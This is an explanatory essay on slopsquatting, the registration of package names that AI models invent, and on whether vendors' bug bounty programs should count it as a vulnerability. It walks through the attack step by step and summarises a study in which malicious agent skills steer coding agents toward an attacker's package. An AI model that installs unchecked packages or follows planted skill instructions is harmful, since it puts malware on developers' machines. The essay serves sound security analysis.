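# Invented package names, false URLs and wrong security advice from AI: security vulnerability or model quality problem?

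## How an invented name becomes an attack, and what a bug bounty decides

AI models that write code sometimes give people install commands for software packages that have plausible names but do not exist. Researchers call this a package hallucination. Models also invent code repositories and web addresses, and they sometimes give wrong security advice. Usually the result is a small annoyance. But anyone can register most unused names, so an attacker can register an invented one, use it to distribute malware and wait for a model to send people there.

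Bug bounty programs pay outsiders for reporting security vulnerabilities. Most AI vendors exclude hallucinations from their programs because they consider false answers a model quality problem. To judge that exclusion, readers need to know how software names work, how attackers use them, and what a bounty program is for.

### Packages, registries and names

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They download packages, which are bundles of ready-made code for jobs such as reading spreadsheets or connecting to a database. Public stores called registries hold these packages, and the two that matter most here are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a study of package names invented by five recent models, the independent researcher Churilov (2026) counted about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI.

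A package manager is the program on a developer's machine that fetches packages from a registry. Python's is pip; JavaScript's main one is also called npm. When the developer types `pip install` and a name, pip looks up that name on PyPI and installs whatever package it finds there. Neither pip nor PyPI checks that the package is the one the developer had in mind.

Package names go to whoever registers them first. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, a project hosted elsewhere has no claim to its name on PyPI if someone else has already uploaded a package with that name, even if the outside project is well known and the package is not. PyPI's maintainers block some names in advance for security reasons, and they remove malware and empty packages that only reserve a name. npm also forbids publishing a package just to reserve its name, but according to its *Dispute Resolution* page, staff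 do not look for offenders.

Anyone with an email address can upload a package. Churilov's statement that neither registry reviews first-time uploads is out of date for npm. In July 2026 GitHub, which owns npm, began automatically scanning every new package (GitHub, *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, 2026). Depending on the result, GitHub publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it, typically within about five minutes. The scan may well catch crude malware, but it does not stop an outsider from claiming a name that models invent.

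Installing a package can also run its author's code. According to pip's *Secure installs* guide, an installation with default settings "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", which means whatever build script the author included. A developer who knows about the option can prevent this by telling pip to refuse packages that ship as source code.

On npm, attacks usually went through the install script, which ran automatically until version 12 of the npm tool in July 2026. By default, npm now runs a package's install scripts only if the developer explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Otherwise it skips the script, prints a warning and still completes the installation, as Gooding explains in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) for the security company Socket.

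GitHub wrote that attackers favor install scripts because they work immediately, without waiting for a program to use the package. But a package's code still runs as soon as the developer's program loads it, and a model that suggests installing a package has usually also written the program that loads it. So the new default probably protects less against invented names than against malware hidden deep in a chain of other packages.

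### The attack, step by step

Suppose models tend to produce the made-up name `placeholder-pdf-tables` when asked how to extract tables from a PDF in Python. Churilov divides the attack into six stages, which would go as follows for this name.

1. The attacker puts thousands of ordinary programming questions to one or more models, pulls the package names out of the answers and looks each one up on the registry. `placeholder-pdf-tables` keeps turning up, and PyPI has no such package.
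2. The attacker opens a PyPI account and uploads malware under that name. A careful attacker wraps it around code that really does extract tables, so that the victim notices nothing odd.
3. Weeks later, a developer who has never had any contact with the attacker asks a model a similar question.
4. The model produces a sensible-looking program and the line `pip install placeholder-pdf-tables`.
5. The developer runs that line, or a coding agent (an AI tool that runs commands itself) does it on the developer's behalf. pip finds the name on PyPI, downloads the package and reports success.
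6. The attacker's code runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read the files, passwords and access keys that the developer can read.

If the developer had asked before step 2, the same command would have found no package under that name, printed an error and installed nothing, and the developer would have lost a minute or two. The model's answer can be word for word the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether somebody has registered the name.

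Churilov assumes the attacker has only an ordinary registry account, with no access to the AI vendor's or the victim's systems, and does not tamper with the model. Uploading packages is free, so the attacker pays only to query the models. Churilov estimates that a sweep on the scale of the study would cost about $1,160. The study collected nearly 200,000 answers from models that invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. An attacker who wanted only a few good names could presumably spend much less.

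Some invented names are useless to an attacker because the registry would not let an outsider claim them. On npm, an organization can own a whole namespace, and Churilov found that all five models invented the same four names inside one belonging to the web framework Ember. In March 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that many invented packages for the language Go pointed to web domains or code-hosting accounts that somebody already owned, and that many invented names for Microsoft's .NET began with a reserved prefix such as "Microsoft" or "Google". The attack therefore depends on the number of registrable names, meaning invented names that an outsider could claim, which is smaller than the total number of invented names.

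Security people call the attack slopsquatting, and it resembles two older attacks. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype the name. In dependency confusion, the attacker learns the name of a company's private package and publishes a public package with the same name, so that a badly configured package manager fetches the public one. Slopsquatting requires neither a typo nor a leaked name. The victim copies the AI's command exactly, and the invented package name may have no correct spelling to compare it with.

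### Where the idea and the word came from

Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, gave the first warning in June 2023. *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023) put popular how-to questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow to ChatGPT and checked every package in the answers. For more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, and more than 80 of 227 about Python, ChatGPT named at least one package that nobody had published.

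Lanyado then tested the attack by acting as both attacker and victim. As the attacker, Lanyado asked the model how to connect Node.js to the database ArangoDB, received the name of an npm package that did not exist, and published a harmless package under that name. As the victim, Lanyado asked a similar question, received the same name and installed the package, which sent the machine's hostname and a directory path to a server. This showed that each step could work for one model and one name, but it involved no outside victim. Lanyado later tested whether strangers would install such a package by uploading an empty one under another invented name and counting the downloads.

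Lanyado's term was "AI package hallucination". Almost two years later, Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind PyPI, coined "slopsquatting" by joining "slop", slang for careless AI output, to "typosquatting". He and Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package-tracking service Ecosyste.ms, had been discussing the registries' logs of failed requests, which list nonexistent packages that people have tried to install. Nesbitt posted the word online, and it spread in April 2025, helped by articles such as *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025).

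### What a bug bounty decides

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its products. Many companies run their programs through a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti. Each company publishes a scope, the rules for which products and kinds of flaw it will consider. According to HackerOne's *Defining Scope* page, a company can list a product as out of scope, so that HackerOne accepts no reports about it, or it can accept reports but warn that it will not pay for them.

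A report that gets past this goes to triage, a first check by the platform's analysts or the company's own. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* says that the triage team tries to reproduce the flaw and confirms whether it is in scope. The status label "triaged", however, means different things on different platforms. HackerOne's *Report States* applies it to a report that reviewers have validated and passed on for fixing, while Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* applies it to one that may be valid but still needs another review. Someone who writes that a vendor "triaged" a hallucination report could therefore mean that reviewers validated it or only that it may be valid.

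The "informative" label causes the most trouble. HackerOne uses it for a closed report that contains valid information but requires no action. Companies often apply it to out-of-scope submissions, issues they have already listed as known, and risks they have decided to accept. It leaves the reporter's reputation score unchanged, whereas "not applicable", for a report without a valid reproducible issue, lowers it by five points. A report can also become informative by default if it waits more than 30 days for further information. Individual companies narrow the meaning further. Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report* defines an informative closure as one where the company found no security impact.

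When a vendor closes a hallucination report as "informative", an outsider can conclude little more than that the vendor plans no fix in response to that report. The vendor may consider the finding harmless, real but out of scope, or real but tolerable. The people who train its models may be working on the same problem separately. A bounty decision determines whether the reporter gets paid and whether the security team takes on the repair, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaw is.

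### Why hallucinations fit the rules badly

Lanyado had already noticed in 2023 that ChatGPT was inventing web addresses as well as packages, and suggesting questionable fixes for known vulnerabilities. An attacker can sometimes claim an invented repository, a project's home on a site such as GitHub, much as they would claim an invented package name on a registry. If the AI invents a URL, the attacker can buy the unused domain and put up, say, a fake login page. Wrong security advice gives an attacker nothing to register, but it can do damage without any preparation by the attacker, because a developer who applies a bad fix leaves the vulnerability open to whoever finds it.

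Invented packages are the hardest to classify. An ordinary vulnerability report shows how an attacker could get into a system or make it do something its owner forbids. A slopsquatter instead uploads a package to a public registry under an invented name that nobody owned, without touching the AI vendor's servers or model. The model's error alone harms nobody, because trying to install a package that doesn't exist just fails. But once an attacker has claimed the name, the install command that the vendor's product supplied can put malware on a user's machine.

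Dependency confusion did fit the bounty rules. Alex Birsan, who disclosed the attack in 2021, had used it to run code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and had earned over $130,000 in bounties. Those companies were paying to protect their own networks. In slopsquatting, the compromised machine generally belongs to a customer of the AI vendor, and the malicious code comes from a registry run by someone else. Invented names therefore fall outside a program that covers only attacks on the vendor's own systems, almost by definition. They have a much better claim if the program also covers ways of turning the product against its users, though the strength of that claim depends on how often the attack would work.

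## The vendors' view: a false answer is a quality problem

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all have rules that exclude false answers from their bounty programs or vulnerability records. Each also allows exceptions that might cover a report about an invented package. All three have changed their wording since 2023, so the date of each rule matters.

### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI exclude

In 2023 Google published criteria for bug reports about its AI products, with a table of the attack scenarios it would and would not accept. It refused reports about "factually incorrect content in your own session", which included hallucinations. Google listed hallucinations in the same row as jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safety rules. It explained that its AI products already had a separate channel for complaints about content. The same table was still in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability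 Reward Program Rules* in March 2025.

That text is no longer current, but Google kept the exclusion when it moved AI issues into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists hallucinations among the content issues that the new program does not cover, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the rules the same way. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google told researchers it did not consider a reward program "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

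In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) asked people to submit such reports through the feedback tool inside each product instead. The tool records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model. This is a better reason than the one from 2023, since an outsider's report may well lack both details. But a bounty program can collect such details too. Microsoft, for example, asks bounty hunters to include the conversation ID in their reports.

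Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on April 7, 2026, covers the consumer versions of the Copilot assistant and pays $250 to $30,000. Its list of exclusions mentions hallucination once, and only for cases where "the model pretends to run arbitrary code provided to it". A researcher might mistake this invented output for proof of a break-in. An invented package name would more likely fall under "content-related issues", which Microsoft also excludes and defines in a separate document on severity.

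Microsoft used to be blunter. In November 2024 it excluded chat responses that appeared "inaccurate, factually incorrect, or offensive", and it used the same words for a hacking event on Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace product, in February and March 2026.

OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers, the serial numbers the security industry uses to catalog vulnerabilities, excludes "model hallucinations". The policy, dated November 20, groups them with jailbreaks as safety matters and asks people to report them through other channels (OpenAI, 2025). It does not determine which reports earn a bounty. OpenAI's original 2023 bounty rules put the content of model responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had "an additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service", as TechTarget reported at the time.

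### How few vendors address the subject

These three companies are unusual in having a position at all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability reporting policies of 264 AI vendors listed by the market research firm Gartner. They found policies for 168 vendors and no reporting channel for the other 96. Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

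The researchers then counted how often those policies put each type of AI issue in or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

| Type of issue | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly refuse reports about hallucination, though they mostly accept reports about prompt injection, which means planting text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The paper by Piao and colleagues gives two acceptance rates for hallucination reports, 17% in the introduction and 14% later on, and both remain in the version revised in January 2026 for the USENIX Security Symposium. The counts support 14%, which is one in seven, while 17% looks like one divided by six.

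Seven listings among 264 vendors is very few. Vendors that mention hallucination usually exclude it, but most vendors have no written position on it, which does not amount to a refusal. For example, the coding tool Cursor's policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities, but its makers still patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The data also stop in August 2025, before Google's new program and OpenAI's first payments for safety reports.

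How a report labels an AI issue seems to matter a good deal. Piao and colleagues point out that vendors tend to accept issues described by the security property they violate, such as access to data, and to exclude those described by a buzzword or a downstream consequence. Vendors are almost evenly split on "harmful or insecure output". The travel company Priceline includes misleading responses in that category, and an invented package could plausibly belong there too.

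The researchers also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI issues. The counts cover every kind of AI issue, so they show only roughly what vendors think about hallucinations:

- Eight vendors saw no demonstrable impact. The software company Asana, for instance, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- Seven considered the behavior expected. The travel site Skyscanner called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models".
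- Five objected that the result was not reproducible.
- Four considered the risk low, among them GitHub, which accepted it as "a security/usability trade-off".
- Two, including OpenAI, answered that they could not patch the problem directly.

On hallucination itself, the researchers quote Amazon, which wrote that such issues may have "no clear application security impact".

Anthropic and Meta address false answers less directly. Anthropic's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, invited "any reports on model safety concerns", which is broad enough to include an invented package but does not promise to pay for one. According to *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security issues such as extracting training data. Meta also excluded problems that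 "cannot consistently be reproduced".

### Exceptions that might let a report in

Google's 2023 criteria excluded hallucinations in a row of their own, with no exception for a false answer that came with a compelling attack scenario. A separate row covered adversarial perturbation, meaning inputs that push a model into a repeatable and highly unexpected output. In that row, Google refused reports of incorrect model output that did not pose "a compelling attack scenario or feasible path to Google or user harm". Critics of the exclusion could easily misread this condition as applying to hallucinations too.

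A catch-all near the end of the table was more promising, since Google would consider an unlisted flaw in an AI tool if it "clearly meets our qualifications for a valid security or abuse issue". To qualify under the abuse rules, a flaw had to be a design or implementation issue that could lead to significant harm. Hallucinations were already listed, so a reporter would have had to present the flaw as something else, such as a product's failure to check install commands before passing them on.

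The current program has a similar clause that lets Google reward other security or abuse issues at its discretion, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. It also pays for specified effects in any kind of product. According to SecurityWeek, these include attacks that modify a victim's account or data, for which Google pays up to $20,000 in its flagship products and up to $15,000 in a second tier that includes its coding agent, Jules. If Jules installed a planted package that then altered the user's data, the effect would be on Google's list, though Google could still reply that a hallucination caused it.

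Microsoft reviews every submission case by case, and a report outside the Copilot program may still earn money under the company's Standard Award Policy. Content issues can go through the same portal as security reports, under the label "AI derived harm". Microsoft also pays for serious flaws in outside and open-source code that affect its online services, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software*. That seems to cover a malicious package inside a Microsoft service, but probably not one on a customer's laptop.

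Other clauses make a report less likely to qualify. Microsoft excludes flaws that are based on third parties and have no qualifying impact on its service. This is a serious obstacle for slopsquatting reports, because the malware sits on somebody else's registry. It also excludes flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", but this is a weaker obstacle, because copying a command from a coding assistant is neither. Microsoft sends reports about flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so someone who blames the model for an invented name could still be subject to OpenAI's rules.

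OpenAI now has the widest opening of the three. On March 25, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Three of its provisions could apply to an invented name:

1. OpenAI accepts prompt injection by a third party that hijacks a victim's agent, if the behavior is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This would fit only if the attacker's package or repository contained instructions that the agent followed. Ordinary malware in a package is not prompt injection.
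2. It accepts other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the report shows "plausible and material harm". An agent that installs an attacker's package under an invented name looks like a fair candidate.
3. It may reward flaws outside its listed categories, case by case, if they open "direct paths to user harm" and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This is the likeliest route when a chatbot only suggests the command and a person runs it.

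OpenAI's announcement does not mention hallucinations. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, as do general breaches of content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse.

### Nobody breaks through a defense

The vendors' case for excluding false answers starts with the definition of a vulnerability. OpenAI's CVE policy covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, the software it distributes, or data. Such a flaw could let someone read, alter or block something they should not be able to.

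A slopsquatter gains no such power over the vendor, and the developer is entitled to install software on their own machine. Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that helps the vendors here, which is that people do not expect a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling of a text that is false.

The best reply is that the malware compromises the confidentiality and integrity of the developer's files, even if the machine does not belong to the vendor. Piao and colleagues describe this outcome-based view in the security literature. It counts a leak of sensitive data as a vulnerability, whatever mechanism caused it.

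Vendors themselves have also moved partway toward this view. OpenAI pays for reports of agents that fall for prompt injections, even though such an agent may act entirely within the permissions its user gave it. This makes the argument that a false answer is not a vulnerability because it bypasses no security control much weaker.

Microsoft can also point to a distinction between malicious behavior and accidental failures, since its supplement for triaging AI security issues covers only intentional, malicious behavior. Slopsquatting is hard to classify this way because it involves both. The model invents a package name by accident, and a criminal then exploits the mistake.

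### The false answer stays in the user's own session

Google's own-session rule makes good sense in its most obvious case, where a user talks a chatbot into an absurd claim that nobody else sees. Without such a rule, people could collect bounties for false answers that they induced themselves and that affected no one else. Microsoft applies the same principle to prompt injection and excludes attacks that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

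But slopsquatting involves two sessions. In the first, the attacker searches for invented package names, and in the second, a developer asks for help. The attacker never enters or sends anything to the developer's session, but the harm still reaches someone other than the person who went looking for the false answer, so the usual reason for an own-session rule does not apply.

A vendor could answer that the attacker has not influenced the second session either. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text enters the victim's session and changes what the model does. In slopsquatting, the model would have given the developer the same answer without the attacker. This difference is real, and it probably best explains why vendors treat prompt injection as an attack and slopsquatting as a defect.

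The absence of malicious text in the conversation does little for the developer, though, and it removes one chance of catching the attack because a filter has nothing to find. Of the vendors' arguments, the one based on this absence fits slopsquatting worst. It fits much better when an answer is false but gives an attacker nothing to register.

### Results vary between runs

A reviewer who cannot reproduce a flaw cannot confirm it or later check whether a fix worked. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and vendors replace the models every few months, so an invented package name that a researcher reports may not appear when the reviewer asks the same question. Microsoft requires that a flaw be reproducible on the latest version of the product.

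But an attacker doesn't need any single question to work reliably. If 10,000 developers ask a question that the model answers with a particular invented name 1% of the time, about 100 of them will see that name. A reviewer who tries the question ten times has a 90% chance of never seeing the name, and might well close the report. The reviewer would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

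These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a handful of manual attempts is the wrong test. A vendor can use a script to ask the same question hundreds of times and measure how often the false answer appears. OpenAI already treats reproducibility as a rate in its 50% rule, though that threshold would exclude the case above. The rule applies only to prompt injection by third parties, and OpenAI has set no figure for other harmful actions by agents.

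This argument's remaining strength depends on how often invented names recur. Lanyado got the same invented name in two separate conversations in 2023, but that is a single case. If most names came up only once, the vendors would be right and the attacker would have nothing worth registering.

### No discrete patch exists

An engineer can usually fix an ordinary bug by changing the faulty code, but a model contains no line of code that an engineer could edit to remove `placeholder-pdf-tables`. The vendor could block that one name, but the model may invent another. Retraining the model might lower the overall rate of invented names, but it takes far more work than a normal fix and could introduce new ones. OpenAI argued on these grounds that model safety issues do not suit bug bounties, since "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and usually take a lot of research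 to solve.

This argument is strong for models but weaker for products, because a vendor can put a check between the model's answer and the user, or between an agent and the install command, without retraining the model. A software team can build and test such checks, though they may or may not work well enough.

Vendors also pay for reports of other problems that they don't expect to fix for good. Anthropic has expanded its bounty to cover its models' safeguards, on the view that safeguards improve with time and attention, as Piao and colleagues put it.

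The title of their paper comes from Google's abuse rules. Piao and colleagues cite the phrase as a reason vendors give for leaving content problems out of scope, but Google used it for a different purpose. Google wrote that a security vulnerability requires a fix, whereas abuse risks "are often inherent to product features" and require protections against exploitation at scale. It offered up to $13,337 for reports of such risks, so at least in that program, it did not treat the lack of a clean patch as a reason to refuse a report.

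OpenAI's newer wording seems a sensible compromise. A report that its models invent package names would offer no discrete remedy, but a report that one of its agents runs install commands without checking the package name might offer one.

### Accepting every false answer would swamp triage

Reviewers' time is limited, and AI has made reports much easier to write. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that in October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its bounty program for open-source software because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. Keverenge (2026) recounts in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had already warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some of which described hallucinated bugs.

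Many of those reports described software bugs that were not real. Most reports of hallucinations would be true, which poses a different problem, because anyone with a script can get a model to produce an endless supply of false answers. If a vendor paid $100 per invented name, which is the smallest cash reward in Google's 2025 abuse rules, twelve names would cover the $1,160 that Churilov estimated a large sweep would cost.

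This is a decisive argument against paying for every false answer, but few critics would need to ask for that. A vendor could accept only reports of invented names that an outsider can register, that recur at some minimum rate, and that lead a user or an agent to install something. Bounty programs already filter in similar ways. Google's abuse rules base rewards on the probability and impact of an attack, and Microsoft pays nothing for low-severity flaws in its Copilot program.

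Vendors can also limit submissions by lowering rewards. Google cut some of its Chrome rewards in 2026, and SecurityWeek reports that Google is phasing out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions, though it still expects total payouts for the year to rise. But the freeze on the open-source program suggests that filters and lower rewards aren't always enough, and someone still has to read a report before rejecting it.

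Vendors could also track such problems without paying bounties for them. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, while only 5% of vendors accepted such issues as vulnerabilities. They recommended dedicated reporting channels, monitoring, and enough data sharing for outside researchers to study the harm, but did not argue that these issues belong in bounty programs.

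Existing rules on known issues would exclude many of these reports anyway. Google does not pay for issues it already knows about, and Microsoft normally excludes those "already known to the wider security community". Once a vendor had accepted one report that its product passes on unchecked package names, it could treat reports of other names as duplicates. A vendor could also reject a general report on slopsquatting as already known, without calling it a quality problem, because Lanyado described the technique publicly in June 2023. A researcher would need to report something new, such as a particular agent that installs an invented package without asking its user.

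## The opposing views: an exploitable weakness, or someone else's to fix

Some security researchers treat an invented package name as a security weakness in its own right if an attacker can learn the name in advance. Others accept that the weakness is real but think registries, coding agents or developers should deal with it. Hardly any of them discuss bug bounties directly. Their arguments come from threat models and older attacks, so applying them to bounty rules requires an inference that the researchers didn't always make.

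### Attackers can predict the mistake

A slopsquatter can exploit a false answer only if they know it before the victim sees it. Suppose a model spread its mistakes evenly over a million invented names. An attacker who registered ten of them would catch one mistake in 100,000. If the ten most common names accounted for 5% of the mistakes, registering those ten would catch one in 20. The attacker's success therefore depends on how often the same mistakes repeat, as well as how many there are.

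Nesbitt, who helped spread the term "slopsquatting", centers the argument on the fact that the same question tends to produce the same fake package. The registries' logs of failed requests are a second source of names, and Nesbitt has heard people call them "toxic waste" because they show which names are worth registering.

In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025), like Churilov, assume an attacker with no special access and a model that nobody has tampered with. They built 439,138 prompts from programming questions and gave them to four models from the GPT and Llama families. All four models invented packages, web domains and GitHub accounts.

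The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. In ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, the nonprofit MITRE (2026) notes that different models have produced the same hallucinations. Predicting hallucinations has also worked outside the laboratory, at least for web domains. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it identified invented domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them.

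A vendor can object that a predictable error is not necessarily exploitable. If a model always gets the date of a particular battle wrong, no attacker gains anything. The objection is right, so the argument from predictability covers only names that an outsider can claim.

The attacker can also predict only that somebody will receive the name, not who. In *AI tools open doors for threat actors*, the security company Darktrace concluded that such attacks were unlikely to target specific organizations and were more of a widespread threat to users of AI tools. That would deter a spy who wants to get into one particular company, but it matters much less to a criminal who will take any passwords.

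### Ordinary users run the attacker's code

The victims Li and Gao consider are typical developers, especially inexperienced ones, who describe a problem in plain language and use the code they get back. They don't try to trick the model or get past its safety rules.

The vendor replies that the developer still chose to run the command and could have checked the package first. Li and Gao give a reason to expect developers to check less than usual, which is that models often make an invented package look real by supplying usage examples, including which functions to call and what types of input they take. But Li and Gao assume that developers don't check, and did not measure how many skip it. The vendor's objection is stronger if many developers do check.

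The severity is harder to dispute, since malware in an installed package can do anything the developer can do. Vendors might answer that package managers are supposed to run code from the packages people choose. A blog post that recommends a malicious package can lead to the same infection, and nobody would file a vulnerability report against the blog.

I think this reply succeeds against the claim that severe harm alone makes something a vulnerability. It is less convincing for a product that writes the command for each user on request and may also run it, because the vendor has a chance to check the package name between the answer and the installation, which the publisher of a blog post does not have.

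### The precedent of dependency confusion

The critics' best precedent is dependency confusion, because companies paid for reports of a flaw that most of them had only partly created. Nesbitt recounts that Birsan found the names of companies' internal packages in leaked configuration files, error messages and public GitHub repositories. If a company had version 1.2.0 of `acme-utils` on its private registry, an attacker could publish version 99.0.0 of a public package with the same name, and some package managers would install the public one because its version number was higher. For example, Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, warned Python developers that one pip option makes it check both a public and a private registry and install the highest version it finds.

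Shopify and Apple were among the companies that paid Birsan $30,000, according to BestHub's *How Hackers Exploit Dependency Confusion to Hijack Packages and Earn Bounties*, a secondhand summary of Birsan's article. The largest reward it mentions is $40,000, for a similar flaw in Azure Artifacts, Microsoft's package hosting service, after Birsan successfully attacked Office 365. Most of the companies paid the maximum their rules allowed.

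Whose flaw was it? People gave quite different answers:

- Birsan told BleepingComputer that the cause was "vulnerabilities or design flaws in automated build or installation tools".
- MacRumors' *researcher breaches systems of over 35 companies* (2021) described a design flaw in some open-source ecosystems.
- Packagist, which runs the main registry for the language PHP, put it down to companies referring to internal packages by name alone, in Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*.
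- The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that catalogs such attacks, blamed the configuration of package managers. In CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, it chose "Negligence" as the closest root cause, though it allowed that developer tools might be responsible.

The companies evidently didn't need to settle this before paying. Apple, for instance, doesn't run npm or PyPI, but it could change how its own machines fetched packages. CNCF records that organizations made their repairs internally, one repository or build at a time. So most of the companies that paid could fix the problem in their own systems, even though they couldn't fix the whole flaw.

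Microsoft gave dependency confusion a CVE identifier with a high severity rating. In its record for MITRE's *CVE-2021-24105*, Microsoft classed the impact as remote code execution, meaning that an attacker's code runs on someone else's machine, and wrote that the flaw "can only be addressed by reconfiguring installation tools and workflows" rather than by correcting the package repositories. NIST's *CVE-2021-24105 Detail*, the US government's entry for the same flaw, describes it as affecting multiple package managers across several languages.

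Microsoft cataloged a weakness that had no single patch and depended partly on other people's software. This counts against the argument that a vulnerability needs a discrete patch.

But the two attacks differ in a way that supports the vendors' position. In dependency confusion, the installer fetches the wrong package even though the developer asked for the right one, whereas in slopsquatting the installer fetches exactly what the command names, and the mistake is in the command. In addition, most of the companies that paid Birsan were protecting themselves rather than their customers. The Azure Artifacts reward is the closest match, because customers use that product too, but even there the attack Birsan demonstrated hit Microsoft itself.

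Birsan distinguished dependency confusion from typosquatting because dependency confusion "does not necessarily require any sort of manual input from the victim". By that standard, a chatbot whose user copies an install command is closer to typosquatting, while a coding agent that installs the package by itself is closer to dependency confusion. I find the precedent most persuasive for the coding agent.

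Nesbitt has suggested that the two attacks could merge. A model might produce a name that is unused on the public registry but matches a company's private package, perhaps because the company's code leaked into the training data. If an attacker registered that name, the company's developers could install the attacker's package by mistake. Nesbitt calls the idea speculative and knows of no documented case. If it happened, the company might well pay for the report under its bounty rules, regardless of the AI vendor's view.

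### Prompt injection, and whether the cause should matter

Vendors can defend treating prompt injection, but not slopsquatting, as a vulnerability by arguing that the attacker causes the model's mistake only in prompt injection. But in slopsquatting, an attacker can also deliberately cause the wrong package to be installed.

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack it calls dependency steering. The attack uses skills, which are instruction files that a coding agent loads as trusted guidance and follows from task to task. An attacker publishes a skill that looks useful but biases the agent toward a package the attacker controls. When a developer using the skill makes a harmless request, the agent writes code that includes that package. The attacker does not tamper with the model, the registry's systems or the developer's request.

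With an ordinary skill, the 14-billion-parameter version of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder invented no package names on three of four sets of prompts, and its rate on the fourth was 1.8%. With malicious skills, it named the attacker's package in 52% to 94% of its answers, depending on the set. Across all five models tested, that range was 21% to 100%.

These were fairly small open models, old by the standards of late 2026. In these tests, the researchers also optimized the skills for effect alone, to find an upper bound, and they measured what the models wrote, not what anyone installed. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current commercial agents. But the gap between the two conditions still shows that a model that almost never invents names by accident can be easy to steer. A vendor that treated bad package names purely as a matter of model quality could reduce the accidental rate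 to zero and still have this problem.

Suppose two developers' agents install the same malicious package, one because it followed a planted skill and the other because it made up the name. The first case looks like prompt injection, although Liu and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary injection because a skill persists. The second is slopsquatting. The damage is the same, and checking package names before installation might stop both.

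There is a decent argument that the cause should still decide the matter. An attacker who can steer an agent toward one package may also be able to make it do other things, such as leak files. A slopsquatter has no control over the agent until the malware runs, and can exploit only the mistakes the model happens to make. A vendor can also remove a malicious skill once it finds one, but an accidental mistake leaves nothing to remove.

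Reviewers can't always tell which case they are looking at. Trend Micro's *The Mirage of AI Programming* describes a package that initially seemed hallucinated. A closer look pointed to data poisoning, meaning bad material in the model's training data, apparently introduced unintentionally. Such an error is neither an attacker's instruction nor a pure invention, and reviewers could not have told the difference from the model's answer alone.

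I think the cause of a flaw should determine who repairs it and how, but it is a poor reason to refuse a report whose actual complaint is that an agent installs packages without checking them. The vendors' distinction is much easier to defend if the complaint is only that a model invented a name.

### What the public catalogs establish

MITRE's ATLAS has two entries that together describe slopsquatting. "Discover LLM Hallucinations" covers searching for invented names, and "Publish Hallucinated Entities" covers claiming them, whether they are packages, websites or email addresses. So MITRE regards invented names as something attackers may exploit, not only as a product quality problem.

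In its July 2026 data, MITRE rates both techniques "Demonstrated". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) says this means that someone has shown the technique works, either in a red team exercise, where security staff play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. MITRE gives prompt injection the higher rating, "Realized", which requires that an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. MITRE's case study on invented packages names "ChatGPT users" as the target but classes the event as an "Exercise", carried out by the security companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security.

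The rating may be out of date for websites. Unit 42 reports that attackers are already registering domains that AI models have invented, and the MITRE entry explicitly includes such domains.

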